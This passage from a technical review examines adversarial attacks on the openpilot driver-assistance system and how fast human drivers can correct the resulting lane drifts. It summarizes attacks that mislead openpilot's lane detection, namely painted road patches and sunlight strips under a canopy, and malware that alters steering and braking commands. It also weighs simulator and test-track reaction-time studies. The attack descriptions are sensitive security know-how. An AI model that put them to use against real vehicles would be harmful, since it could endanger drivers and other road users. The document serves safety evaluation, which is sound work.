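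To test whether leaving the lane would lead to a crash, Sato and colleagues connected openpilot to a driving simulator. They placed a concrete barrier to the left of the lane on a simulated highway and had a truck approach in the opposite lane on a local road. On each road, they ran the car ten times from each of 18 starting positions, which varied in distance from the patch and in placement across the lane. The car hit the barrier or the truck in all 360 runs. Openpilot first steered the car back toward the center of the lane, as it should, and then the patch caused it to steer left.

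The simulated patch was about twice as long as the longest in the main experiment, so this perfect score may not apply to shorter patches. The simulation also had no driver to intervene.

The last experiment tested whether a real car's other safety functions would prevent a collision. The researchers used a 2019 Toyota Camry with openpilot installed, on a quiet dead-end road. They reproduced the patch's effect without a physical patch, by feeding openpilot the false lane positions from the simulator while the car drove at about 28 mph past cardboard boxes just outside its lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack, five times with its front and five times with its side. It never touched them in ten runs without the attack.

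The lane-departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same lane detection as the steering and therefore followed the same false lane. Automatic emergency braking never activated either. The forward-collision warning, one of Toyota's own functions, sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before the collision. At 28 mph, the car was then less than 6 meters from the boxes. A driver who reacted in 0.75 seconds, half the Highway Patrol's reaction time of 1.5 seconds, would still have been too late.

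The failure of the lane-departure warning is the most important result, because any warning that uses the same lane positions as the steering will fail in the same way. The emergency braking result is harder to generalize. According to the Camry's manual, the system brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. It may also recognize a cardboard box less reliably than a truck, and it is poorly suited to preventing contact with the side of the car.

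A driver could avoid the attack by taking over as soon as the patch comes into view, but under 20% of the people who saw the still images said they would do so in time. Up to 15% said they would also take over for a clean patch. The participants thought the survey was about road surfaces in general, and 79% of them had experience with at least one lane-centering system.

Sato and colleagues excluded people who said they would take over on the same road without any patch. This makes sense because the attack targets people who use lane centering, but it also removes the most cautious drivers. The survey asked only whether people would take over. A driver who answered no might still put a hand on the wheel or watch the road more closely, and then react faster once the car began to drift.

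### The missing road test

Sato and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately, and no experiment covered the whole sequence from a printed patch on a real road to a driver trying to correct the car. Besides the three experiments above, they built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and filmed a printed patch on it with openpilot's camera. In 12 lighting conditions, from very dim to as bright as an overcast midday, openpilot's desired steering angle was 20° to 24° to the left. Without the patch, it was 0.9° to the right.

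| Experiment | Patch | Camera images | Car | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded roads | Digital | Recorded and altered | Calculated movement | None |
| Paper road | Printed | Live | None, camera on a tripod | None |
| Simulator | Digital | Simulated | Simulated | None |
| Camry | None, false lane fed in | Real, but overruled by the false lane | Real | On board, but not the subject of the test |

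The results agree well. On the paper road, for example, openpilot output a steering angle of 24.5°, close to the 23.4° that the researchers had calculated in advance. But a full-size patch on a real road could still have a different effect because of wet asphalt, vibration, shadows or other traffic. Sato and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They had no private test site, and openpilot would not switch on in the Camry below 28 mph, so a full test was too dangerous.

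Their definition of success can also count an attack as successful when the car is still in its lane, because they measured how far the attack moved the car from the path it would otherwise have taken. A car that was already 20 centimeters right of center could count as having left the lane on the left while still 20 centimeters inside it. Even a car that did reach the line might have had only a mirror over it. The simulator and Camry tests partly make up for this, because the researchers counted collisions in those.

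The researchers could test only openpilot, because it was the only production system with open-source code. They cite reports that it performed about as well as Autopilot and Super Cruise, and they argue that other systems with similar neural networks should be vulnerable in principle. That is plausible, but the timing may differ. A system with stricter steering limits or more stable lane detection could take longer to leave the lane, and an extra second would make a great difference to a driver.

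None of this makes Tesla's reply convincing, because it gave no timing. The study makes a strong case that an attack can move a car out of its lane faster than most drivers could respond to the movement. It is weaker evidence of what real drivers would do, because it relies only on a number from a handbook and answers to a survey.

### Later attacks and newer software

Fooling the lane detector does not always change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks made a detector fail more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the vehicle's behavior. Software that runs after the detector, such as object tracking or route planning, can compensate for the error. The 2026 paper therefore calls for tests on real hardware in which the car's own movement changes what its camera sees next.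 Sato and colleagues calculated that feedback in their main experiment but did not test it with a physical patch.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised 2026) comes closer to such a test. It uses openpilot 0.9.5, a much later version than the one Sato and colleagues attacked. The attack uses sunlight that falls through openings in a canopy or fence beside the road, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the road, as they would to place a patch. The light forms bright strips inside a shadow, and the lane detector mistakes them for painted lines.

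In the simulator, the newer openpilot showed some of the resilience that Wang and colleagues describe. It mistook a single bright strip for a lane line but stayed on course by using the real markings or the curb. It left its path only when it detected a complete false lane. The attack could then make the car miss a left turn, cross into oncoming traffic or leave the road. The attack's success rate varied with speed and strip length, and averaged 93% with the longest strips.

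The researchers then drove a 2022 Honda Civic with openpilot past a real canopy on a closed site. Openpilot mistook first one strip and then the other for a lane line, and steered the car into cardboard barriers. Unlike the patch study, this test showed a physical pattern misleading the camera of a moving car. But because the site was small, the test lane was only 1.6 meters wide, less than half the width of a normal US lane and narrower than the Civic. The researchers also don't report how often they ran the test or how fast the car was going. The test shows that sunlight can mislead the newer software on a real car, but it gives no useful estimate of how much time a driver on an ordinary road would have to respond.

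The attack also needs the right weather and sun. In five US cities, the researchers found suitable conditions during about 2% to 17% of daylight hours, depending on the city and the height of the canopy. An attacker would also need a suitable property next to the road.

Other attacks avoid some of these constraints but have their own. The shadow study describes a 2021 attack by Jing and colleagues that misled Tesla's lane detection with markings on the road. To design the markings, an attacker first had to extract internal camera images from the Autopilot computer. In another attack, by Cao and colleagues, the attacker drives ahead of the victim with a patch on the back of the car. The patch moves with the traffic, but it is large and the driver behind can easily see it.

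The researchers tested whether people would notice the strips of sunlight by showing 60 licensed drivers simulated videos and asking them to press a key whenever something seemed abnormal. On a wet road, 85% missed the attack. In sunny conditions, 80% missed it, and only 20% pressed the key, compared with 14% in the sunny video without an attack.

The participants had more time to look than most drivers would, because the car in the attack videos moved at only 5 to 6 mph. But the car followed the simulator's own driving function, so the study tested whether people notice strange light on the road, not whether they notice a car drifting out of its lane. The survey by Sato and colleagues has the same gap. The shadow study also takes its 2.5-second reaction time from Sato and colleagues and adds that drivers using lane centering may need longer, but neither team timed a driver correcting a car.

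## Simulated drivers with different reaction times

The patch and shadow studies had no driver, but a simulation can include one as a set of rules for what the driver notices, how long the driver takes to act and what the driver then does. Two studies have run openpilot with a simulated driver who normally took 2.5 seconds to react. In one, the driver prevented no hazards when the attack simply turned the wheel, while in the other the driver prevented almost half of the accidents. Much of this difference comes from the rules each study gave its driver.

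### A driver who brakes

In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022), Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues assumed that an attacker already had malicious software in the car. This software changed openpilot's commands on their way to the steering, accelerator and brakes, so the attacker did not need to mislead the camera. It made these changes when a wrong command would do the most harm, such as when the car was already close to a lane line.

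The researchers ran openpilot 0.8.9 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In each 50-second run, the car approached a slower one at 60 mph. They tested six attacks, whose false commands made the car speed up, slow down, steer left, steer right, steer while speeding up, or steer while slowing down. They ran each attack 240 times. A run counted as hazardous if the car got too close to the one ahead, stopped for no reason or left its lane.

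The model driver noticed any warning from the system, a speed more than 10% above the set speed, and any command to accelerate, brake or steer that exceeded a fixed limit, even for a hundredth of a second. The driver took 2.5 seconds to act and then braked hard, reaching half of full braking after 1.2 seconds and 95% after 1.5. The driver responded to sudden steering in the same way, so apparently never steered back. The attack ended as soon as the driver acted.

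In the first set of runs, the false commands were large enough for the driver to notice. Zhou and colleagues report hazards in almost 100% of runs without the driver and in 76.6% with the driver. Their detailed results allow a closer estimate. The driver prevented 511 hazards, but the hard braking caused 228 new ones, for example by stopping the car in the lane, where another vehicle could hit it from behind. Since 1,104 of the 1,440 runs with the driver were hazardous, the number without the driver must have been

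1,104 + 511 − 228 = 1,387, or 96%

The driver helped most when the attack changed only the car's speed. False acceleration took an average of 3.3 seconds to cause a hazard, and the driver halved the number of collisions. Attacks that only steered, or steered and accelerated, caused a hazard after an average of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. The driver prevented none of these hazards because the simulation assumed a fixed reaction time of 2.5 seconds. Even these average times would have met comma's earlier one-second target.

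In the second set, the false commands stayed within the limits. Hazards occurred in 83.4% of these runs, and the driver prevented only one. Slow reactions explain only part of this, because the driver often had time to act. Attacks that slowed the car took an average of 2.8 seconds to cause a hazard, and attacks that only accelerated it took 5.0 seconds. But the simulation's rules allowed the driver to notice only commands beyond the limits, which the attack avoided. A real driver can't see the commands but can feel the car brake or see a lane line getting closer, so the result depends more on how the researchers defined a noticeable event than on what people notice.

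### A driver who steers back

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who responds to the car's position in the lane. They ran openpilot 0.9.7 in MetaDrive, another open-source simulator. The car drove at 50 mph and started 60 or 230 meters behind another car. In five of the six scenarios, the car ahead kept a steady speed, sped up, slowed down, braked to a stop, or moved out of the lane to reveal another car. In the sixth, a third car cut in. They ran each scenario ten times at each starting distance, for a total of 120 runs per type of attack.

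The researchers simulated the effect of a patch on the road, not the patch itself. When the car crossed the place where the patch would be, they altered the curvature of the path that openpilot's network had chosen, by an amount meant to match the attack by Sato and colleagues. They describe the change as 3%, and as equivalent to up to 10° of steering. A 3% change to a nearly straight path would hardly move the car, so the percentage may refer to something else, and it is hard to tell how strong the attack was. In a second type of attack, they falsified the distance to the car ahead, as a patch on the back of that car might. A third type combined the two.

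Without a driver or any safety function, every attacked run ended in an accident. In the lane-centering attack, this meant the car left its lane or hit a car beside it.

The model driver steered back to the center of the lane after a fixed delay, which began when the lane-departure warning sounded or the car came within 0.5 meters of a lane line. If there was danger ahead, the driver braked after the same delay. Chen and colleagues then varied the delay, with no automatic safety function. The table gives the share of accidents that the driver prevented.

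| Reaction time | Lane-centering attack | False distance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 77.5% | 53.3% | 70.8% |
| 1.5 s | 55.8% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| 2.0 s | 58.1% | 55.0% | 68.3% |
| 2.5 s | 48.3% | 40.0% | 69.2% |
| 3.0 s | 52.5% | 43.3% | 60.8% |
| 3.5 s | 40.0% | 41.7% | 53.3% |

In the lane-centering attack, the driver did slightly better at 2.0 seconds than at 1.5, and better at 3.0 than at 2.5. It would be strange if waiting longer helped, and chance is enough to explain it. For a share p measured in n runs, the usual 95% margin of error is

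margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 120 runs and a share near 50%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. For the difference between two such shares, it is almost 13 points. The two increases, of 2 and 4 points, are well within that margin. The 22-point drop from 77.5% to 55.8% is too large to explain by chance if the runs are independent.

The 120 runs may not be independent. If the ten repeats of each scenario and starting distance tended to end the same way, they would provide much less information than 120 independent runs would. In the extreme case, they would amount to only 12 independent results, with a margin of error of about 28 points for each share. Some runs may also be missing. No whole number of successes out of 120 gives the reported 58.11%, and another figure in the results, 47.27%, matches 52 out of 110.

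Chen and colleagues conclude that drivers do better with reaction times below 2 seconds. Under the lane-centering attack, only the driver with a 1.0-second reaction time did clearly better, and the figures aren't enough to rank reaction times between 1.5 and 3.0 seconds. Even the fastest driver failed in 27 of the 120 runs.

### Why the slow driver sometimes succeeds

It is surprising that a driver who takes 2.5 seconds could prevent 48.3% of the accidents. A centered RAV4 in a 3.6-meter lane has a margin of 0.735 meters, so it comes within 0.5 meters of the line after moving 0.235 meters. At a constant sideways acceleration, the car uses up

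√(0.235 / 0.735) = 57%

of its time to the line before the model driver's delay even begins. For the driver to have 2.5 seconds left, the drift would have to take about 5.8 seconds in total. The patch attack by Sato and colleagues took about 0.9 seconds, which would leave the driver 0.4 seconds.

The simulated attack may have been much weaker than the patch, or the car may have had to go well past the line before the run counted as an accident. The driver's braking may also have helped. In the runs with a 2.5-second delay, the driver steered in about 42% of cases and braked in 30%.

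The delay may also have sometimes started before the attack. Even without an attack, the car came within 0.5 meters of a line in four of the six scenarios, and within 0.07 meters in the one where the car ahead slowed down. A driver who had begun to respond to the car nearing a line could have steered back just as the attack took effect. Zhou and colleagues saw similar behavior in the older version of openpilot. It touched or crossed a lane line about once every two seconds without an attack, although none of these cases counted as a hazard.

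On real roads, a fixed 0.5-meter trigger would work well in some places and badly in others. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 280 hours of driving in over 60 car models. On fairly straight roads with clear markings, the cars stayed within 0.2 meters of the center, so a RAV4 in a 3.6-meter lane would almost never set off the trigger. But the paper also shows deviations of 0.4 meters where lanes merged, 0.8 meters where white lines were hard to see on pale pavement, and 1.2 meters in a sharp curve. On a 2.7-meter local road, even a perfectly centered RAV4 is only 0.285 meters from each line, so the model driver would correct constantly. A real driver would soon get used to being that close and would need some other sign that something was wrong.

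The model driver also has information that an attack could take away. Chen and colleagues changed the path but not the detected lane lines, so the lane-departure warning still had their correct positions. A real patch shifts the detected lines, and the warning never sounded in the Camry test by Sato and colleagues. Worn markings, tar marks and shadows can cause the same problem without an attacker. In *Limitations*, comma gives a single list of conditions that can impair both openpilot's lane centering and its lane-departure warning.

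A driver watching the road can see the real line approaching, whatever the software detects, but has to judge the distance by eye while also watching traffic. The simulated driver detects the 0.5-meter distance exactly and immediately. A simulated reaction time of 1.0 second therefore differs from an alert person's because it excludes the time needed to notice the drift.

### Automatic braking can help or interfere

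When emergency braking was the only safety function switched on, it prevented about 40% of the accidents in the lane-centering attack, even though it is not meant to keep a car in its lane. Chen and colleagues explain that the car was speeding toward the one ahead, so the brakes activated and stopped it before it left the lane.

In one version of this test, emergency braking activated in 49 of the 120 runs and prevented 48 accidents. The success rate therefore depended almost entirely on how often the car ahead was close enough to trigger the braking. On an empty road, it would not activate, and the car would leave its lane.

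The simulated brakes also react unusually early. They apply 90% of full braking when the time to collision, in seconds, falls below the car's speed in meters per second divided by 3.8. At 50 mph, the threshold is

22.4 / 3.8 = 5.9 seconds

If the car ahead is going 30 mph, the brakes come on at about 53 meters, and half of the runs started at only 60 meters. The brakes never activated in the Camry test, so the simulation probably overstates how often emergency braking would stop a lane departure on the road.

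Emergency braking is designed to prevent forward collisions, and it did this far better than the driver when it had an independent sensor. When the attack falsified only the distance to the car ahead, braking with this sensor prevented every accident, compared with 40.0% for the driver alone with a 2.5-second reaction time. Braking that used the falsified distance prevented only 19.2%.

This is a good reason to give emergency braking priority over the driver, as Chen and colleagues did. But when the attack affected both the distance and the steering, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, while the driver combined with emergency braking and a simulated version of the panda's safety checks prevented only 50.0% to 51.7%. The researchers blame the priority given to the brakes. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), an earlier study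 by some of the same researchers, describes such a ranking. Emergency braking comes first, then the driver, then cruise control, and a higher-priority command overwrites a lower-priority one. If the driver's steering correction is overwritten, the car slows down but can still leave its lane.

The results don't show that such a conflict caused the drop, though it is plausible. The prevention rate was 38.3% with the driver and the safety checks but no emergency braking, and adding the brakes increased it by about 12 points. The drop therefore appeared when the researchers added the checks, and they don't explain why. In the other two attacks, adding the checks to the driver changed the rate by 5 points or less. To isolate the effect of priority, the researchers would have to run the driver and the brakes together without the checks, once giving the brakes priority and once giving it to the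 driver. A real car also has separate controls for braking and steering, so emergency braking doesn't have to stop the driver from steering.

The driver alone also did better against the combined attack than against either attack separately, at 69.2% compared with 48.3% and 40.0%. This may be because the false distance gave the driver more reasons to brake. The driver braked in 64% of these runs, about twice as often as in the lane-centering attack, and a slower car takes longer to leave its lane. If so, braking prevented many of the accidents with little help from steering, which would also explain why the rate hardly changed between reaction times of 1.0 and 2.5 seconds.

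Any correction also depends on tire grip. With the driver, the checks and emergency braking all active, 47.3% of accidents in the lane-centering attack were preventable on a dry road. The rate was about the same at half the friction, which the researchers compare to heavy rain, but fell to 18.3% at a quarter of the friction, comparable to ice.

### Software in place of the driver

Software might be able to take over instead of the driver if human reactions are too slow. Chen and colleagues tested this with a simple neural network trained on normal driving. Every hundredth of a second, the network used the previous 0.2 seconds of data on speed, distance to the car ahead, lane position and past commands to predict how openpilot should steer and accelerate.

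The software then compared this prediction with openpilot's actual commands and kept a running total S of the difference δ, minus a small allowance b for normal disagreement:

S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + δ(t) − b(t))

Small differences therefore cancel out unless they persist. When the accumulated difference passed a threshold, the network took control of the car, and it gave control back to openpilot once the difference between them was small enough.

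The network prevented 40.0% of accidents under the lane-centering attack, 32.5% under the false-distance attack and 23.1% under both together. Although it had no human reaction time, it did worse than the driver with a 2.5-second delay in every case. Under the false-distance attack, it avoided almost all collisions with the car ahead, but in 66% of runs the car left its lane or hit a car beside it.

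The test shows that this particular network steered badly, which is little evidence that people recover from an attack better than software does. Chen and colleagues call the network basic and say that a more advanced model is needed. They also assumed that the network received correct data from independent sensors. This weakens the evidence further, because a car with a reliable second measurement of its lane position could give that measurement to its normal lane-centering software.

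### Toward more realistic drivers

Some newer attack simulations leave the driver out or represent the driver only as a time limit. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* compares the time available at different speeds with a 2.5-second limit. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) runs openpilot in CARLA under misleading lane conditions and evaluates the system's own driving decisions.

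*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds false steering and acceleration to a simulated car, then records separately how often a human takes over and how often the car crashes or leaves the road. These measures are more informative than the prevention rate in the study by Chen and colleagues, which can't show whether a driver who failed acted too late or never acted.

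In the simulator study by Loeb and colleagues, 21% of participants did not react. If the same share of simulated drivers did nothing and prevented no accidents, the prevention rate at a reaction time of 1.0 second would fall from 77.5% to about 61%.

A more realistic simulation could give each driver a different reaction time. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) does this in a traffic simulation by drawing the times from a normal distribution with its extremes cut off, but this leaves out the long tail of very slow drivers seen in real takeover times. The simulation also lets driving performance recover gradually after the takeover.

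Another approach is to model why drivers are slow to react. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) simulates a driver who supervises an imperfect lane-centering system while dividing attention between the road and another task. The driver gets information about the car's position only while looking at the road, and that information is imprecise. In an attack simulation, how soon such a driver noticed a drift would depend on where they were looking when it began, so the model would produce the delay instead of using one chosen in advance.

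The recovery also needs a better model, because the simulated drivers in both openpilot studies follow a fixed program once they act. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) measured how people used the steering wheel and pedals in the first seconds after taking over in a full-scale simulator, and based a computer model on the data. These measurements could show how well people correct the car once they have started, but not how long they take to notice a silent failure, because a touchscreen message told participants when to take over.

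## Real drivers when steering fails without warning

The simulated drivers in the two openpilot studies waited a fixed time before acting. How soon real drivers act depends on how fast the car drifts, what they feel through the wheel, where they are looking and whether they expect the car to correct itself. Researchers have studied these influences by having people supervise automated driving that then goes wrong.

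### Faster drifts, faster responses

Mole and colleagues tested an unusually wide range of silent steering failures. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car as it drove around a bend at 18 mph on a road 3 meters wide. They kept their hands loosely on a steering wheel that turned by itself. In every 15-second trial, the software added a constant error to the car's rate of turn, so the car began to drift toward the edge of the road. Participants took control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

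The researchers graded each failure by how long the car would take to reach the edge of the road if nobody steered. In the most severe case, the car stopped turning and went straight, which would have taken it off the road in 2.23 seconds. The mildest would have taken 19.5 seconds. The researchers repeated four of the 28 failures and mixed them with the others so that participants could not learn a pattern.

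For a failure that would carry the car to the edge in F seconds, the average time left when the participant took over was

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × F

Subtracting this from F gives the average response time, counted from the start of the failure:

response time = 0.64 × F − 0.33

The table applies these formulas to the four repeated failures. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the car starts in the middle of the road and its lateral deviation grows with the square of the time.

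| Time to the edge if nobody steers | Average response time | Average time left | Deviation at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 0.4 m |
| 4.68 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s | 0.5 m |
| 7.12 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 m |
| 9.55 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s | 0.5 m |

The same drivers, with their hands on the wheel, needed an average of 1.1 seconds to respond to the most severe failure and 5.8 seconds to respond to the mildest in the table. The 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues took from a driver handbook is more than twice the first average and less than half the second. The longer times include a period when the drift was too small to see.

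The deviation varied much less than the response time. Participants typically let the car move about half a meter before they took over. After moving that far, a RAV4 still has more than 20 centimeters to spare in a 3.6-meter highway lane, but it has already crossed the line in a 2.7-meter lane on a local road. Drivers might act earlier in a real car, because the simulation had no car body and participants only had to keep their own viewpoint between the road edges.

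These results apply to an attack if the time to the edge is measured the same way. A driver seated at the center of the car has to move 1.8 meters to reach the highway line, but the RAV4's mirror only 0.735 meters. At a constant sideways acceleration, the longer distance takes √(1.8 / 0.735) = 1.56 times as long. The slowest attack that Sato and colleagues would count as a success brings the mirror to the line in 2.5 seconds, so F is 3.9 seconds and the average response time is 2.2 seconds. At that point the car would be 0.55 meters off center but still inside its lane, and a moderate correction would keep it there.

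The dirty road patch took only 0.9 seconds on average, which makes F 1.4 seconds and the response time 0.57 seconds. A driver who corrects as hard as the attack steers would have to act within 0.64 seconds, so this response would be just fast enough. But none of the participants faced a failure this fast, and the formula can't hold for every value of F, since it gives a response time of zero when F is about 0.5 seconds. The experiment suggests that an alert driver can stop a gentle attack, but it can't show whether the same driver could stop the patch.

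Responses also vary a lot around these averages. Mole and colleagues attribute about 61% of the variability in the time left to differences among the same person's responses and 35% to differences between people, so a driver who responds quickly once may be slow the next time.

The researchers used this variation to predict how often drivers would leave the lane. They assumed that a driver needs at least half a second to bring the car back. If the car would reach the lane edge 2 seconds after a failure, they predicted that 1.3% of responses would come too late. They consider this a best case, because participants had an empty road, little to look at and a steering error in every trial. In studies of planned takeovers, surprised drivers were about a second slower than experienced ones. With that second added, the model predicts that more than 75% of responses would come too late when a car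 stops steering on an ordinary bend, on a rural road at 60 mph or a motorway at 70 mph.

### The cues that prompt a correction

Researchers disagree about what makes a driver correct a drift. In a threshold model, the driver acts once the error is large enough. In an accumulator model, the driver adds up the error over time, so a small error that lasts can prompt the same response as a large one that has just begun. *Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation* (Goodridge, Billington and colleagues, 2021) compares the two models using data from 50 drivers exposed to silent steering failures of different severity.

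Mole and colleagues think accumulation could explain why their participants had more time left when they took over during milder failures. But a driver who acts once the car is half a meter off center would produce much the same response times, so their data do not show which explanation is right.

Drivers' expectations may also delay their response. Mole and colleagues cite a simulator study of silent failures in adaptive cruise control, in which drivers braked later than they did when driving manually. In one model that reproduces this delay, drivers ignore whatever they expect the car to handle. Drivers could also be late to steer if they ignore the small drifts that lane centering usually corrects.

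A sudden movement of the steering wheel is harder to ignore. Mole and colleagues phased in each error over half a second to remove this cue. Their simulator also did not move or make vehicle sounds, so participants had to rely mostly on sight. Mole and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed detection.

In a real attack, a driver holding the wheel might feel the error before seeing it. openpilot's limit of 0.25° per 10 milliseconds lets the steering wheel turn 5° in 0.2 seconds. If the patch attack builds up steadily and the car reaches the highway line in 0.9 seconds, the car will have moved less than a centimeter sideways in the first 0.2 seconds. A driver holding the wheel could probably feel it turn by then, while a hands-free driver would have to notice the turn in their peripheral vision or wait for the car to move. An attacker could avoid this early cue by turning the wheel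 more slowly, but that would also give the driver more time.

### Steering errors on a real highway

In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW tested hands-free drivers on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. They recruited eight regular users of partial automation and 12 people who had never used it. The recommended speed was 65 to 70 mph. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat had a second set of pedals and could make the car drift toward the right shoulder. Each participant experienced one drift with an urgent takeover request and, later, one with no warning.

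The researchers had usable video of 18 participants. All of them responded between 0.42 and 1.44 seconds after the sideways movement began, even though they first had to reach for the wheel. They began to steer almost as soon as they touched it.

Participants took significantly longer to respond to the drift without a warning. That drift always came second, so if practice made them faster, the true benefit of the warning is larger than the measured difference. But they might also have relaxed after finding the first drift harmless, which would make the true benefit smaller.

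Even the slowest participant was more than a second faster than the 2.5-second benchmark, so having their hands off the wheel doesn't by itself make drivers that slow. But the safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was paying attention and no other vehicle was close by. Drivers who looked away or were very tired would probably have done worse.

Witt and colleagues conclude that attentive drivers can control such errors. This is true by their definition, because nobody crashed, swerved or lost control. However, several drivers crossed the lane line with one wheel before they recovered. The shoulder was wide and empty, so this was harmless, but the same response next to a truck or a barrier could have ended in a collision. The researchers mention a follow-up study in which drivers reacted faster when another object was close to the car, so faster reactions may partly make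 up for having less room.

In later interviews, some participants said the system was responsible for the driving, or that it would always warn them early if they had to take over. They had still grabbed the wheel as soon as the car drifted. An obvious sideways movement at highway speed seems to prompt even people who misunderstand their role to correct the steering.

### Watching the road without acting

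An obstacle ahead is a different test, because the steering works normally and the driver has to realize that the car will not avoid it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. After about 30 minutes of highly reliable automated driving, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a garbage bag or a stationary car.

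*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the responses of 76 of these drivers. The researchers had told them beforehand that the system had limitations, including with objects in the lane, and reminded them to watch the road when they looked away too long or too often. Thirty drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and 46 did not. The car drove at up to 43 mph. The obstacle was briefly visible from further away, then reappeared about 3 seconds before the car would reach it. The car did not brake or warn the driver.

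Twenty-one drivers crashed. ISO describes these crashes in its specification, although some of the drivers never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not change the crash rate or make them respond earlier.

Drivers' expectations mattered more. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they had realized too late, or not at all, that they needed to step in. All of them reported high trust that the car would handle the situation. But the researchers asked about trust only after the event, when a driver who had just waited for the car to brake would naturally report having trusted it. The ratings may therefore be poor evidence of whether trust measured in advance would have predicted the crash.

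About 70% of the drivers who crashed had spent relatively little of the preceding half hour looking at the road ahead. They were looking at the obstacle when they needed to react, but their earlier behavior suggests that they had already left much of the supervision to the car.

Despite these experiments, holding the wheel may still help when the steering itself fails. A steering error moves the wheel under the driver's hands, whereas an obstacle ahead does not. This would explain why research cited by ISO found that drivers recovered better from sudden steering faults with a hand on the wheel, while Pipkorn and colleagues found no benefit. A slow drift may fall between these cases, since the driver can see it but may still expect the car to correct it.

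Holding the wheel and watching the road are therefore imperfect signs that a driver is ready. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* likewise cites earlier work in which both were only weakly related to a safe takeover.

### Distracted drivers, with and without a warning

A warning can bring a distracted driver's attention back to the road, but the driver still has to understand the traffic and reach the controls before steering, as Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues point out.

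Takeover times vary widely even when everyone gets a warning. Besides the 520 cases with a mean of 2.72 seconds, Liang and colleagues discuss 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, with an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. They attribute the gap to differences between real cars and simulators. The drivers may also have differed, since manufacturers often test their cars with trained staff.

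Heavy traffic can slow a takeover more than a phone conversation does. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues include, younger drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic increased the time only to 2.76 seconds. In another experiment, drivers were reading and the situation was not urgent. Younger drivers took 3.6 seconds and older drivers took 4.3 seconds.

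Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, measured takeover times in a RAV4 running openpilot. Fourteen people with no experience of automated driving rode on a straight test track at 30 and 50 km/h (19 and 31 mph). An alarm signaled them to take over while they were watching the road, naming the colors of words on a phone, searching for screws in a bag or typing a text backwards on the phone.

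With no other task, participants took over in 0.82 seconds at the lower speed and 0.76 seconds at the higher one. While typing, they took 1.60 and 1.35 seconds. The alarm always sounded 30 seconds after openpilot started, so they may have learned when to expect it, and drivers on a public road would probably take longer.

Without an alarm, a driver who is typing would notice a drift only after looking up or feeling the car move. The researchers recorded where participants looked, so it is possible to estimate how long this might take. At 50 km/h, their glances at the phone while typing lasted 3.54 seconds on average, with only 0.95 seconds on the road in between. If a drift begins just as the driver looks down, and the driver then needs the 0.76 seconds measured without a distraction, the response comes after

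3.54 + 0.76 = 4.3 seconds

If the drift begins halfway through the glance, the driver responds after about 2.5 seconds. This optimistically assumes that the driver recognizes the drift immediately after looking up. But a sharp movement of the car could make the driver look up sooner.

A reminder to watch the road may not shorten such a glance. The system that Witt and colleagues simulated gave its first reminder after a driver had looked away for 3 to 5 seconds and requested a takeover 4 seconds later.

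The table compares the situations. Times for failures and drifts run from the start of the error, and times for alarms run from the alarm.

| Hands | Eyes | Situation | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the wheel | On the road | Simulated failure, 2.23 s to the edge, no warning | 1.1 s on average |
| On the wheel | On the road | Simulated failure, 9.55 s to the edge, no warning | 5.8 s on average |
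| Off the wheel | On the road | Highway drift, with or without a warning | 0.42 to 1.44 s |
| Off the wheel | On the road | Alarm on a test track | 0.76 to 0.82 s on average |
| On a phone | Mostly on the phone | Alarm on a test track | 1.35 to 1.60 s on average |
| On a phone | On the phone when the drift begins | Drift without a warning | About 2.5 to 4.3 s (estimate) |

The 2.5-second benchmark is longer than an attentive driver needs to respond to an abrupt error, even with hands off the wheel, but too short for a driver who has just looked away. Drivers can also take much longer to respond to a slow drift, though they usually have more time to correct it.

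Mental distraction alone has a smaller effect. In half of their trials, Mole and colleagues asked participants to count particular letters they heard while supervising the car. In those trials, participants took over later, by 0.19 seconds on average, and the car came about 10 centimeters closer to the edge of the road. When a failure would send the car over the edge in 2 seconds, the distraction raised the predicted share of late responses from 1.3% to 4.4%.

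### Takeovers in everyday driving

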